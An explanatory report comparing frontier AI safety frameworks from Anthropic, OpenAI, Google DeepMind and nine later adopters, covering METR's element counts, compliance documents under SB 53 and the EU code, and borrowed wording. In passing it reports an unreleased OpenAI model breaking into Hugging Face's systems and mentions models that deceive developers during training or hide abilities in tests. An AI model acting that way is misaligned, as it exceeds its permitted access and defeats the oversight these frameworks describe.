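# How Later AI Safety Frameworks Compare with Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

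## What frontier safety frameworks are and who has published them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, meaning harm on the scale of a biological attack or a crippled power grid. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework. The leading three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their first versions in that order between September 2023 and May 2024. Nine more developers had followed by December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has since made something similar a legal duty for the largest developers, and the European Union has written its own expectations into a code of practice.

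### The basic logic

In a frontier safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company has promised to add safeguards before going further, or to stop.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattack. *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In early August 2026, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical ability while the model is still in development, whatever the plans for release. By August 18, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had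 put a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, the first it has given to any model.

In practice, OpenAI was also reacting to another of its unreleased models, which had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of OpenAI's pauses would probably have happened even without a framework.

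*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, divides the conditional promise into two tests. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as well as the leading three. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without extra protection. Once a model crosses it, the company applies an *acceptable training or deployment threshold*, which tests whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold and still be released to the public. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating together with the safeguards it intended for the release.

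Most of these companies already had policies for ordinary AI risks. The Forum argues for a separate document to cover risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond what search engines and other existing tools already offer; the harm is severe and large in scale; there is a credible path from the model to the harm; and the harm might arrive too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for a late response to help. AI developers mostly lack the kind of failure records that nuclear engineers use to estimate such risks, because the abilities they worry about are new or do not exist yet, so their estimates are largely qualitative. The if-then form is attractive because it lets a company commit to a response before it knows when, or whether, the dangerous ability will appear.

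### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first to adopt it, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy paired levels of capability with the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

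In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which turned the practice of three companies into an international promise. Four more companies have signed since. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the published documents, the signatories agreed to publish frameworks that lay out how they will evaluate their models for severe risks and how they will reduce those risks. The measures for reducing risk are information security (chiefly protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft), safeguards on deployment, and practices that hold the company to account.

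By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published something that METR counts as a framework. Besides the leading three they were:

- Microsoft, Amazon and Meta;
- Nvidia, the chip maker;
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company;
- Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses;
- Magic, a start-up that builds coding models;
- Naver, a South Korean internet company;
- G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi.

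METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM has summarized its existing AI governance without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. The Frontier Model Forum gives a higher count of firms that published after signing, "more than a dozen", but does not list them all. METR's count is a year old, so some of the eight may have published since.

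Being listed in the index does not show that a framework is good. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it, and the companies that made the Seoul commitments promised only to publish a framework.

### The documents in force in December 2026

Companies revise their frameworks, sometimes heavily, so a comparison depends on which versions it uses. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the table gives the version that was current in June 2026. For the eight developers below Meta, the best evidence is METR's December 2025 list, which gives the titles of their frameworks but no version numbers. Any of the eight may have revised its framework in 2026.

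| Developer | Title | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 (revision announced August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | Current in June 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | Current in June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |
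| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | – | Current in December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | – | Current in December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |
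| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | – | Current in December 2025 |

Anthropic revises its policy most often. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2, and Anthropic has published five versions since. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes, and even small ones can matter. Version 2.2 was a "minor revision" to a footnote, but it widened the set of insiders (people with inside access who might steal a model) that one of the company's security standards does not have to stop.

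Anthropic rewrote its policy in Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The policy keeps the if-then logic in a table that sets capability thresholds beside Anthropic's plans and the industry-wide recommendations.

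Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. Risk Reports give Anthropic's reasoning about the overall danger from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, whereas the 2023 text included a duty to pause. Comparing Microsoft's or Amazon's framework with version 2.2 of Anthropic's means using a standard that Anthropic has since dropped.

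OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the oldest text of the three leading frameworks, and the company has announced that the framework will change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way because models were nearing or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI said more mildly that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. Its September assessment of Astra still used the existing thresholds.

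The later adopters have revised their frameworks less. At the end of 2025, METR's index listed updates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but for only one later adopter, xAI. Meta has since replaced its original Frontier AI Framework with a document under a new title.

### Voluntary frameworks and compliance frameworks

Some developers now publish a second document that addresses legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that where the law requires more, or something different, it will respond in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework does this. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a counterpart, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's voluntary framework. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements. It also says the Preparedness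 Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

The legal requirements come mainly from two sources. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the framework must describe how the developer identifies, mitigates and governs catastrophic risks, including risks from models that it uses only internally. It must also cover governance structures, cybersecurity practices and alignment with national and international standards. The statute, which METR quotes, also requires the framework to include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, applies to the companies that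 sign it. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote its compliance framework with both regimes in mind, and its table of contents shows the full range of topics: identifying and analyzing risks, deciding which are acceptable, safeguards, security, incident response, model reporting, outside experts, and who inside the company is responsible for what.

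A company's two documents may cover different risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Its compliance framework sets risk tiers for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework might mark OpenAI down for not tracking manipulation, even though the compliance framework covers it.

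The threshold for "catastrophic" also differs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, SB 53 sets it at the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum refers to tens of billions of dollars when describing the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic uses the word for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in its compliance document.

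SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A prudent company lawyer would presumably want firm minimums in the enforceable document and ambitions in the voluntary one, but whether that reasoning led either company to separate the two is a guess. Anthropic says it separated them to keep the voluntary policy focused on the risks it considers gravest. The two documents' roles may still overlap, since Anthropic allows that the voluntary policy may itself meet some legal requirements.

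### What "second-tier" can mean

"Second-tier", applied to the nine later adopters, can mean that a company published its framework later, that its models are less capable, or that its framework is less detailed. A company can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Take timing. Meta published its first framework after OpenAI, but its current text is the newer of the two: OpenAI's dates from April 2025, while Meta's second version appeared only after METR had drawn up its December 2025 list. Capability and detail come apart as well. xAI builds general-purpose models meant to rival those of the leading three, yet METR found only six of the nine elements it looks for in xAI's framework, against all nine in that of G42, which few people would call xAI's equal as a model developer. (METR was recording whether an element is present, and a sentence can be enough for that.)

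A company that writes little about catastrophic risk is not necessarily careless. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasize domain-specific risks. Cohere's list includes insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, which are plausible worries for a company whose customers are businesses. How much such a company ought to write about biological weapons depends on what its models can do, not on whether it published its framework earlier or later than others.

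## Which elements recur and which are missing

METR has compared the contents of the frameworks since August 2024 in successive editions of its *Common Elements* report. For each element, such as weight security or a promise to halt, the report quotes the passages METR found in each company's framework. Since March 2025, it has also included a table of the companies for which METR found such a passage. METR does not grade the passages, so a company with one vague sentence on an element gets the same entry as one with four detailed pages.

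METR drew its list of elements from the three leading companies. The first edition covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and identified eight components that their frameworks shared. By March 2025 nine more companies had published frameworks, and METR checked these for the same components. It also split one of the eight, the conditions for halting, into separate elements for deployment and development, which made nine. The next edition, published on December 9, 2025, keeps the nine and adds the related passages of the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53.

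Because the list was drawn up this way, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were almost certain to contain every element, and later frameworks get no credit for anything those three left out. A high total means that a framework covers the same topics as those three.

| Element | What METR looks for | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
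| Weight security | Measures against theft of model weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | A commitment not to deploy without adequate safeguards | 9 |
| Halting development | A commitment to stop developing a model without adequate safeguards | 8 |
| Full elicitation | An intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
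| Evaluation frequency | When and how often the company will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Intentions for internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | An intention to revise the framework | 12 |

METR lists companies under each element. Sorting the same entries by company gives these totals:

| Developer | Elements (of 9) | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 | None |
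| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, full elicitation, evaluation frequency |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds, weight security, halting development, full elicitation |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds, both kinds of halt, full elicitation, evaluation frequency |

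### Most of the gaps are in the if-then promise

Of the 108 possible entries for twelve frameworks and nine elements, 19 are missing. Eighteen of these fall in the five elements that make up the if-then promise: capability thresholds, full elicitation, evaluation frequency and the two kinds of halt. Nearly every framework has the other four elements, which could also appear in an ordinary software company's security policy.

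Cohere's framework has only those four elements. It describes multifactor authentication, strict limits on staff access to unreleased model weights, rewards for people who report security flaws, and filters that catch unsafe outputs. These are sensible precautions, but METR found nothing in the framework that ties stronger protection to more capable models.

All twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments. As METR quotes the text, signatories promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. METR found no capability threshold in the frameworks of Cohere, Nvidia or Naver, and no commitment to halt development or deployment in Cohere's. These omissions are in tension with the Seoul commitments, but METR does not accuse any company of a breach, and a company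 could define intolerable risk without setting a capability threshold.

Naver is the only one of the twelve companies for which METR found nothing on weight security, yet its testing schedule is among the most definite. It aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and suggests computing power as a rough indicator of that increase. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a comparable limit of six months of accumulated improvements.

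Full elicitation is the rarest element. A framework without it can miss dangerous abilities, and its other commitments do not make up for this. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in a test and then help an attacker who has found a way around the refusals. Further training, better prompts and access to tools can also bring out abilities that a quick test misses. Microsoft plans for this in some detail. It may fine-tune the model on the ability being tested, connect it to the most helpful tools, and scale the effort to a realistic attacker's resources. METR found no such intention at Magic, xAI, Nvidia, Naver or Cohere.

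The omission probably matters most where a company's other promises depend on test scores. Magic committed to adding a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. If Magic made little effort to get the model's best score, the result could fall below that threshold and delay the other commitments.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks provide for halting development or deployment, but only six provide for both. METR gives two reasons to halt development as well as deployment. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers, may only be detectable and fixable during training. Amazon says it will not deploy a model that crosses a threshold until adequate safeguards are in place, but METR found no similar promise from Amazon to stop training.

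A presence count is best at finding omissions like Amazon's, which take little judgment to establish and raise a specific question for the company. But the result depends on how METR divides up the elements. Halting was a single component on the August 2024 list, so Amazon would probably have had no gap there.

The Frontier Model Forum describes more uniformity in its own review, which does not score the frameworks. It sees an emerging consensus on three risk domains (weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack and dangerous autonomous behavior) and reports that every member's framework covers at least two of them. But the Forum reviewed only its own six members, which all have eight or nine elements in METR's table, so the review leaves out the companies with most of the gaps. It also mostly describes what "some developers" or frameworks "typically" do, without naming those that do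 otherwise.

The Forum's review is more useful than METR's nine elements for comparing the baselines companies use to measure added risk. A baseline can be fixed at a point in the past or move with whatever is available now. METR's table shows that OpenAI and Amazon both have capability thresholds, but not that their baselines differ. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Amazon's equivalent compares the model with "other publicly available research or tools" and gives no date, so it becomes harder to reach as public tools improve. The Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep".

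### How much it takes to count as present

Nvidia's entry for halting development is based on one sentence, in which the company mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Nvidia does not say there what would make a pause necessary or how long one would last. Microsoft gets the same entry for writing that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods are adequate.

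Some other commitments to halt are only implied. In the passage METR quotes, xAI sets two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate must be below one half on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. Presumably xAI would hold back a model that failed, but it doesn't say so in that passage. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes the same passage for both kinds of halt. In it, the company gives examples of when it would judge a risk acceptable for further development or deployment, and readers must infer that it would otherwise stop. Naver writes that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proven effective, and adds that "in theory" there may be cases in which it should not deploy.

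Magic has no entry for halting deployment, though its policy seems to contain such a commitment. Magic writes that its safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" if its tests reveal a dangerous ability. METR quotes that sentence in the December edition, but under deployment safeguards. In August 2024, METR described Magic's policy as including a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them and putting safeguards in place. If Naver is counted as having this element, Magic should be too, which would bring its total to eight.

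Accountability has the loosest standard. Under METR's definition, a company need only *intend* to set up internal and external oversight, and METR's summary refers only to intentions to "explore" such mechanisms. All twelve companies qualify. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance and a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. xAI says it assigns an owner to each risk and may alert law enforcement to an imminent threat. Naver lists only internal bodies (a discussion forum for its teams, a working group and the board), which meets only half of METR's definition.

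Every company also commits to updating its framework. Microsoft schedules a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and G42 promises an annual external review. Naver is counted because it says it will continuously update its framework. Since such a general statement is enough, counting the companies that have this element doesn't show how they differ.

METR's changes between editions give a rough idea of how much the entries depend on the reader's judgment. Seven entries differ between March and December 2025. Three are for xAI, which had replaced a draft with a revised framework. METR newly credited it with halting deployment and accountability, and no longer credited it with evaluation frequency. The other four are for companies that seem not to have changed their documents. METR newly credited Cohere with deployment safeguards, Meta with evaluation frequency, and Nvidia with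 accountability and halting development. METR's index recorded no new version from any of these three companies in 2025, and in the December edition Cohere and Meta still describe the quoted document as their first. Most likely METR interpreted the same text more generously in December.

Only four of the 108 entries changed between the two editions, but this moved Nvidia from three elements to five, taking it from a tie with Cohere for the fewest to a tie with Naver. None of the entries for OpenAI or Google DeepMind changed, although both companies published new versions of their frameworks between the editions. Small differences in later adopters' totals therefore mean little, since a gap of one or two elements could come from a generous reading of a single sentence.

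METR quotes the passages behind each element it marks as present, so readers can check those entries. To check an absence, they have to read the whole framework. In a note about comparing the frameworks with the law, METR says that it may have overlooked relevant elements or that a company may keep them in separate compliance documents. The table also covers only what companies have written. Nvidia may test its models thoroughly without having promised to, and a company whose framework has all nine elements may neglect several of them in practice.

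### What the 2026 revisions change

METR's December table predates the current frameworks of at least three companies. Meta's nine entries describe its original framework and may not apply to the replacement. OpenAI's entries are still current because METR used the version that remains in force.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17. According to the summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it makes two main changes. It adds a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It also raises the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. METR had already found thresholds and weight security in the previous version, so neither change should affect an entry.

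Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.4, appears to have lost full elicitation by METR's definitions, though METR has to interpret each text and might judge this one differently. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to do at least basic fine-tuning first. In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions elicitation only in the changelog, when describing older versions. It promises instead to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish evaluation results in its Risk Reports. Anthropic may well test its models as hard as before, but it no longer commits to doing so in this document. On a strict count, that leaves it with eight elements, one fewer than G42.

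Anthropic's framework probably still includes evaluation frequency, but in a different form. Anthropic has replaced the old testing intervals with a Risk Report every three to six months, which must include evaluations of the models it covers. Anthropic also promises a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

The two halts are harder to classify. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to withdrawing a model or pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Outside those situations, it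 says it would "strongly consider" pausing. GovAI concludes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but notes that it did not lower any existing safeguards.

If a halt counts only when it applies regardless of what competitors do, Anthropic now has neither kind of halt, and its total falls to six, the same as xAI's in December. If Nvidia's "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" are enough to count, Anthropic keeps both kinds.

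## Borrowed terms, structure and wording

METR's count shows which topics the frameworks share, but not whether one company borrowed from another. Amazon and Google DeepMind both write about "critical capability", which may be a borrowed term. Magic and Microsoft both run general tests first and look for dangerous abilities only if a model does well, but they give these steps different names, so only the structure matches. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a "critical" level but attach different duties to it. Two frameworks may also be similar because both companies copied the same law rather than each other.

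An acknowledgement is the best evidence of borrowing. Without one, a claim of borrowing requires that the supposed source came first, that the shared phrases are so unusual that two teams would be unlikely to write them independently, and that there is no earlier text that both could have used. Few of the pairs below meet all three conditions.

### What OpenAI took from Meta

In the best-documented case of borrowing, OpenAI drew on the framework of a later adopter, Meta. Meta's first framework included a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's April 2025 version lists five criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's text came first, since METR's March 2025 edition already covered it, and OpenAI had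 no such list in 2023.

OpenAI changed what it borrowed, replacing "catastrophic" with "severe", which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also added a requirement that a risk be measurable. It puts abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously, such as a model's capacity to copy itself and survive unaided, into separate "Research Categories" with lighter obligations.

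The Frontier Model Forum gives four reasons for having a separate framework: added danger, large-scale harm, a credible path to that harm, and too little time to respond. These are nearly the same tests in different words. Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Forum, so the criteria are now closer to ideas the industry shares than to one company's own.

OpenAI is fairly open about borrowing from other frameworks. It writes in another footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google DeepMind also cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Forum as background to its current framework. Amazon and Microsoft credit METR or the Forum for specific help, but neither names a competitor as a source, so the case that they borrowed from competitors depends on comparing wording and dates.

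### Microsoft's scale and its wording

In December 2023, OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and allowed deployment only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. Microsoft's February 2025 framework has the same four levels, the same two ratings and the same deployment limit. The labels alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, because security teams have long graded software flaws from low to critical. The wording of the thresholds is better evidence, and some of it is closer to Google DeepMind's than to OpenAI's.

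| Subject | Earlier text | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, critical level | OpenAI, 2023: "an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | "an expert's ability to develop a highly dangerous novel threat" |
| Cyberattack, critical level | OpenAI, 2023: "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | "novel and effective strategies against hardened targets" |
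| AI research | Google DeepMind, May 2024: "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | The same thirteen words |
| Securing weights | Google DeepMind, May 2024: "hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | The same words without the comma |

The phrase about AI research is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Two teams could easily choose "hardened targets" independently, but it is very unlikely that both wrote "at a fraction of human labor costs" in the same sentence by chance. The phrase about workstations is weaker evidence, because Google DeepMind and Microsoft both refer to work on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization, and may have drawn on the same security guidance.

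In its February 2026 revision, Microsoft says it draws on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The published report cannot be the common source of the matching sentences, because it appeared in June 2025, four months after Microsoft first published them. Unpublished drafts circulating among the Forum's members could still explain the overlap. Direct borrowing from both companies seems more likely to me than coincidence, but Microsoft does not acknowledge it.

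In April 2025, OpenAI removed two of the scale's four levels, "low" and "medium", because they played no operational part in its work. Microsoft kept all four levels in 2026, and its scale is close to OpenAI's original.

### Amazon's "critical capability"

Google DeepMind built its first framework, in May 2024, around "Critical Capability Levels". Amazon's equivalent is the "Critical Capability Threshold". Amazon published its framework as part of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who evaluated one of Amazon's Nova models under it.

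By then "threshold" was an ordinary term in the field. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the same month, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind. Only "critical capability" might therefore be borrowed, and Amazon could have come up with that phrase independently.

METR advised both Google DeepMind, which thanks it for expertise, and Amazon, which thanks it for feedback, so it might have passed along the term "critical". But the corresponding heading in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, is "Hazardous Capability Thresholds", which is slight evidence against this.

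Amazon may have taken the name, but it left out much of the mechanism. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before it reached the critical level, to leave time for safeguards. Amazon tests whether a model has reached the threshold and describes no such margin. It also sets a single threshold for each risk domain, whereas Google DeepMind had separate levels in biology for helping amateurs and for helping experts.

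### Naver's sixfold rule

In June 2024 Naver announced that it would test every three months, or sooner after a sixfold increase. The closest match is Google DeepMind, which a month earlier had set its intervals at three months of fine-tuning progress and a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for tests every three months, but its threshold was a fourfold increase in "effective compute".

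Three months is a natural interval that any company might choose. Six is a more arbitrary number, so its appearance in both rules is unlikely to be a coincidence, although Naver would have had little time to adopt it.

The number refers to something different in each framework. Google DeepMind defines effective compute as a measure that combines model size, the amount of training data, algorithmic progress and computing power. A sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Naver (2024) applies the factor to "performance", but it is unclear what sixfold performance would mean, since a model that answers half the questions on a test correctly cannot get six times as many right.

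Neither company's framework now centers on this kind of rule. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external deployment, and reassesses later versions if their abilities have changed materially. Naver moved to what it calls a "service-centered" framework in its 2026 revision. Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reports that the criteria now cover context as well as performance.

### The same structure under other names

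G42's framework resembles Anthropic's in structure more than in vocabulary. In version 2.2 of its policy, as quoted by METR, Anthropic used "Capability Threshold" for the point at which it needed stronger protection and "Required Safeguards" for the standard that applied. G42 likewise defines capability thresholds as points at which a model "requires substantially enhanced safeguards". It also grades its safeguards, with one set of levels for deployment and another for security.

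G42's framework could plausibly have been modelled on Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's, and there is no good reason to single out Anthropic's. Anthropic began pairing abilities with protections in 2023, well before G42 published, but Google DeepMind also had separate levels for security and deployment by May 2024, and those are at least as close to G42's arrangement. Some of G42's wording resembles OpenAI's. G42's biological threshold concerns a person "with only introductory biology experience", and OpenAI's 2023 threshold gives an "introductory undergraduate biology course" as an example of basic training.

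Similar biology thresholds are also weak evidence that one company borrowed from another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the published thresholds mostly described, with slight variations, a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, helped G42 draft its framework. SaferAI has its own terms for the if-then structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the "if" a threshold on a key risk indicator and the "then" a threshold on a key control indicator. These terms come from a risk-management proposal that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. An adviser who knows every published framework can introduce one company's structure to another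 without anyone copying a competitor's document.

Even the three leading companies structured their frameworks differently at first. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on the 2024 version, treats Google DeepMind's critical levels as the counterpart of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's risk scores. It adds that Google DeepMind and OpenAI rated individual abilities, whereas Anthropic's levels were broader. A company that adopted Anthropic's levels, even under another name, would therefore have adopted a different unit of assessment from Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's.

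Magic and Microsoft both test models in two stages. Magic's first stage is the coding benchmark that triggers its tests for dangerous abilities. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" of general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, then a "deeper capability assessment" of models that do well. METR's template similarly puts a "General Capability Threshold" before the thresholds for hazardous capabilities. The template refers to METR's *Common Elements* report, whose August 2024 edition already described Magic's policy, so Magic probably had the structure before METR put it in a template. It is unclear where Microsoft got it. Developers could also have arrived at it independently, since running the cheaper tests first is an obvious way to save money.

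### A shared title and a shared law

Microsoft called its document the "Frontier Governance Framework" fifteen months before OpenAI gave its compliance framework the same title. In it, OpenAI credits METR's original proposal and "industry best practices" without mentioning Microsoft. The dates show that Microsoft did not take the title from OpenAI, but the words are too common to conclude that OpenAI took it from Microsoft.

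The contents of OpenAI's compliance framework draw more on the company's own earlier work. The framework replaces the names High and Critical with numbered tiers, but Tier 2 for biological weapons repeats the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development at the Critical threshold, but the compliance framework does not require one at Tier 3. It relies instead on a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

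Microsoft and OpenAI define loss of control in similar words because both were writing with the EU's code of practice in mind. The code, published in July 2025, contains the phrase they share. In February 2026 Microsoft described a model that can no longer be "reliably directed, modified, or shut down", and three months later OpenAI described an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The dates and similar wording therefore don't show that OpenAI copied Microsoft. Microsoft's change log lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as additions that followed the final code. The two companies' similar definitions of manipulation, as the strategic distortion of human behavior, also come from the code.

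Besides changing its list of risks to fit the new laws, Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. It says it made this change to align with regulatory obligations.

This kind of overlap will probably grow. METR (2025) has released a sample framework, based mainly on the EU code, into the public domain, so any company may reuse its language without attribution. The sample dates from August 2025, too late to explain the wording of the twelve original frameworks.

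### What "critical" requires

Shared labels are most misleading when readers assume that companies using the same label have promised to do the same things. The table shows what several companies promised to do at the level they call "critical".

| Developer and date | What follows at the critical level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to high |
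| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | If safeguards are not ready as a model nears the level, a hold on deployment or development, or additional protocols |
| Meta, early 2025 | An end to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No public deployment until safeguards are in place |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and safeguards during development after that |
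| Microsoft, February 2026 | Further review and mitigations before deployment, with the strongest security |

Microsoft changes the meaning of "critical" the most. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a high rating barred deployment and a critical rating barred development. Microsoft requires "further review and mitigations" at both levels, and adds only stronger security at the critical level. It also promises to pause if it cannot mitigate a risk, whether or not that risk is rated critical.

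Amazon's critical thresholds for weapons and cyberattack are closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. A model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon, and it reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. In both cases, the company withholds release until safeguards are ready. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack requires a model to find and exploit flaws without human intervention, or to carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal, so a model at that level would almost certainly have crossed Amazon's threshold earlier. The labels match for automated AI research, where both companies reserve "critical" for full automation.

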